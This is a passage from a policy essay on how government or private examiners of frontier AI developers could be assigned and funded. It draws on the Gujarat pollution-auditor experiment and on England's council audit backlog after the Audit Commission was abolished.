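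Developers would have no say in who examined them and couldn't dismiss an evaluator for being strict. The evaluators would still face political pressure, which the sponsors could reduce by giving the evaluators' director a fixed term and letting the evaluators publish findings without political approval.

A government examiner would also need money and staff. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. That would cover the $85 million cost, in the earlier example, of two separate examinations of all six developers with a shared test library. But an authorisation only sets a limit, and Congress has to vote for the money separately. Most federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while METR's advertised pay for researchers starts at $250,000. Congress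 would have to allow higher salaries, or CAISI would have to hire outside specialists.

Timing is another difficulty. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, government evaluators might not start work until September 2028. Private examiners would have to do the evaluations until then.

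### Changing who pays in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit an outside audit every year, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

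The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 were randomly assigned to the new system and 240 stayed under the old one. Under the new system, a lottery assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then visited a random 20% of the sites to repeat the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

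The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This makes it unlikely that more honest people had simply been chosen by the lottery. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

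Gujarat had many private auditors both before and during the experiment. They became more truthful when the experiment changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. This is strong evidence that having a single body assign auditors can greatly reduce leniency, even when many firms do the auditing. The regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

The experiment made these changes at the same time, so it can't show whether a lottery and a central fund would have worked without the repeat measurements. Those measurements may have mattered a great deal because they exposed lies quickly, so a government that copied only the lottery might not get the same results.

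Rechecking is also harder for AI. An engineer can put a second probe into the same chimney and compare two numbers, but there is no number for whether a developer monitors its models well enough. A second team could still rerun a sample of tests and read some of the same logs. In the earlier example, an examiner that used a shared test library and repeated one developer's examination each year would cost $7.5 million, or 15% of what the single body spends.

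*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another experiment by the four economists in Gujarat. The regulator inspected some plants twice as often as usual, timing the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. So although a lottery may be a good way to assign examiners to AI developers, it may work poorly for deciding what they examine.

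### English councils without auditors

England has decades of experience with a single assigner. From 1983 the Audit Commission, a public body, appointed the auditor of every English council. Until 2012 its own staff did about 70% of the audits and private firms did the rest, so it was also the largest examiner. In its last years at full size, it had about 2,000 staff and spent around £200 million a year, mostly from fees. Some of that spending went on inspecting services rather than checking accounts.

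The government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the commission, and expected to save more than £1 billion over ten years. In 2012 the commission transferred the audits done by its own staff to private firms, and fees fell by up to 40%. It closed in March 2015. Councils gained the right to appoint their own auditors, but about 98% of eligible bodies let a new nonprofit company, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), appoint auditors for them.

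England therefore still had one body assigning auditors to almost every council, but it no longer had a public examiner. Most audits arrived on time for a few years, and then the system failed.

| Accounts for | Audits finished by the deadline |
|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 87% |
| 2018–19 | 57% |
| 2019–20 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 1% |

The deadline moved several times, so the years aren't fully comparable. But by September 2023, 918 audits were overdue. The government then set dates by which councils had to publish their accounts, whether or not the auditors had finished. To meet those dates, auditors issued hundreds of disclaimers, which state that the auditor can't give an opinion. In November 2024 the head of the National Audit Office disclaimed the accounts of the whole UK public sector for the first time, largely because so much information from councils was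 missing or unaudited.

Abolishing the commission can't easily explain all of this, since most audits were still on time three years later. Low fees are another likely cause. PSAA's own first contracts, which began with the 2018–19 accounts, cut fees by a further 23%. A council that received both this cut and the earlier one of the full 40% paid less than half of what it had before 2012. But the earlier cut happened under the Audit Commission, so the commission had also set low fees.

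Auditors also had more to do. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the national audit regulator demanded more evidence from auditors, including on the value of property and pensions. The pandemic caused delays, and many councils had cut the finance staff who prepared their accounts. Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, found that fewer than 100 people in England were qualified to lead these audits and that no single organisation was responsible for the system as a whole.

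Scotland and Wales kept public audit bodies that appoint auditors and do much of the work themselves. They also had delays, but far smaller ones than England's. This suggests that public examiners help, though Scotland and Wales also have far fewer councils to audit.

The system in England failed mainly because there were too few auditors. There is little sign that PSAA sent councils lenient auditors or that councils influenced its choices. It could stop councils from shopping around, but it couldn't make up for the shortage, and its low prices probably drove some auditors away. When it signed new contracts for the 2023–24 accounts, fees rose by about 150%.

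An assigner for AI could make the same mistake, because people who can examine frontier models are even scarcer and developers pay them very well. It would need to set fees high enough to cover thorough work and to choose examiners on quality first. It might also employ a few of its own examiners, who could take over if a private examiner closed or lost its licence.

The UK government has moved towards a similar arrangement for councils. In December 2024 it announced a Local Audit Office, which it planned to open in autumn 2026, and in July 2025 it introduced the legislation for it in a bill on English devolution. The office would take over from PSAA in appointing auditors and managing their contracts, and would also set the rules for audits. The government also wants public providers to do some of the audits again. England would then have a single assigner and some public examiners, as it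 did before 2012, although private firms would probably do most of the work.
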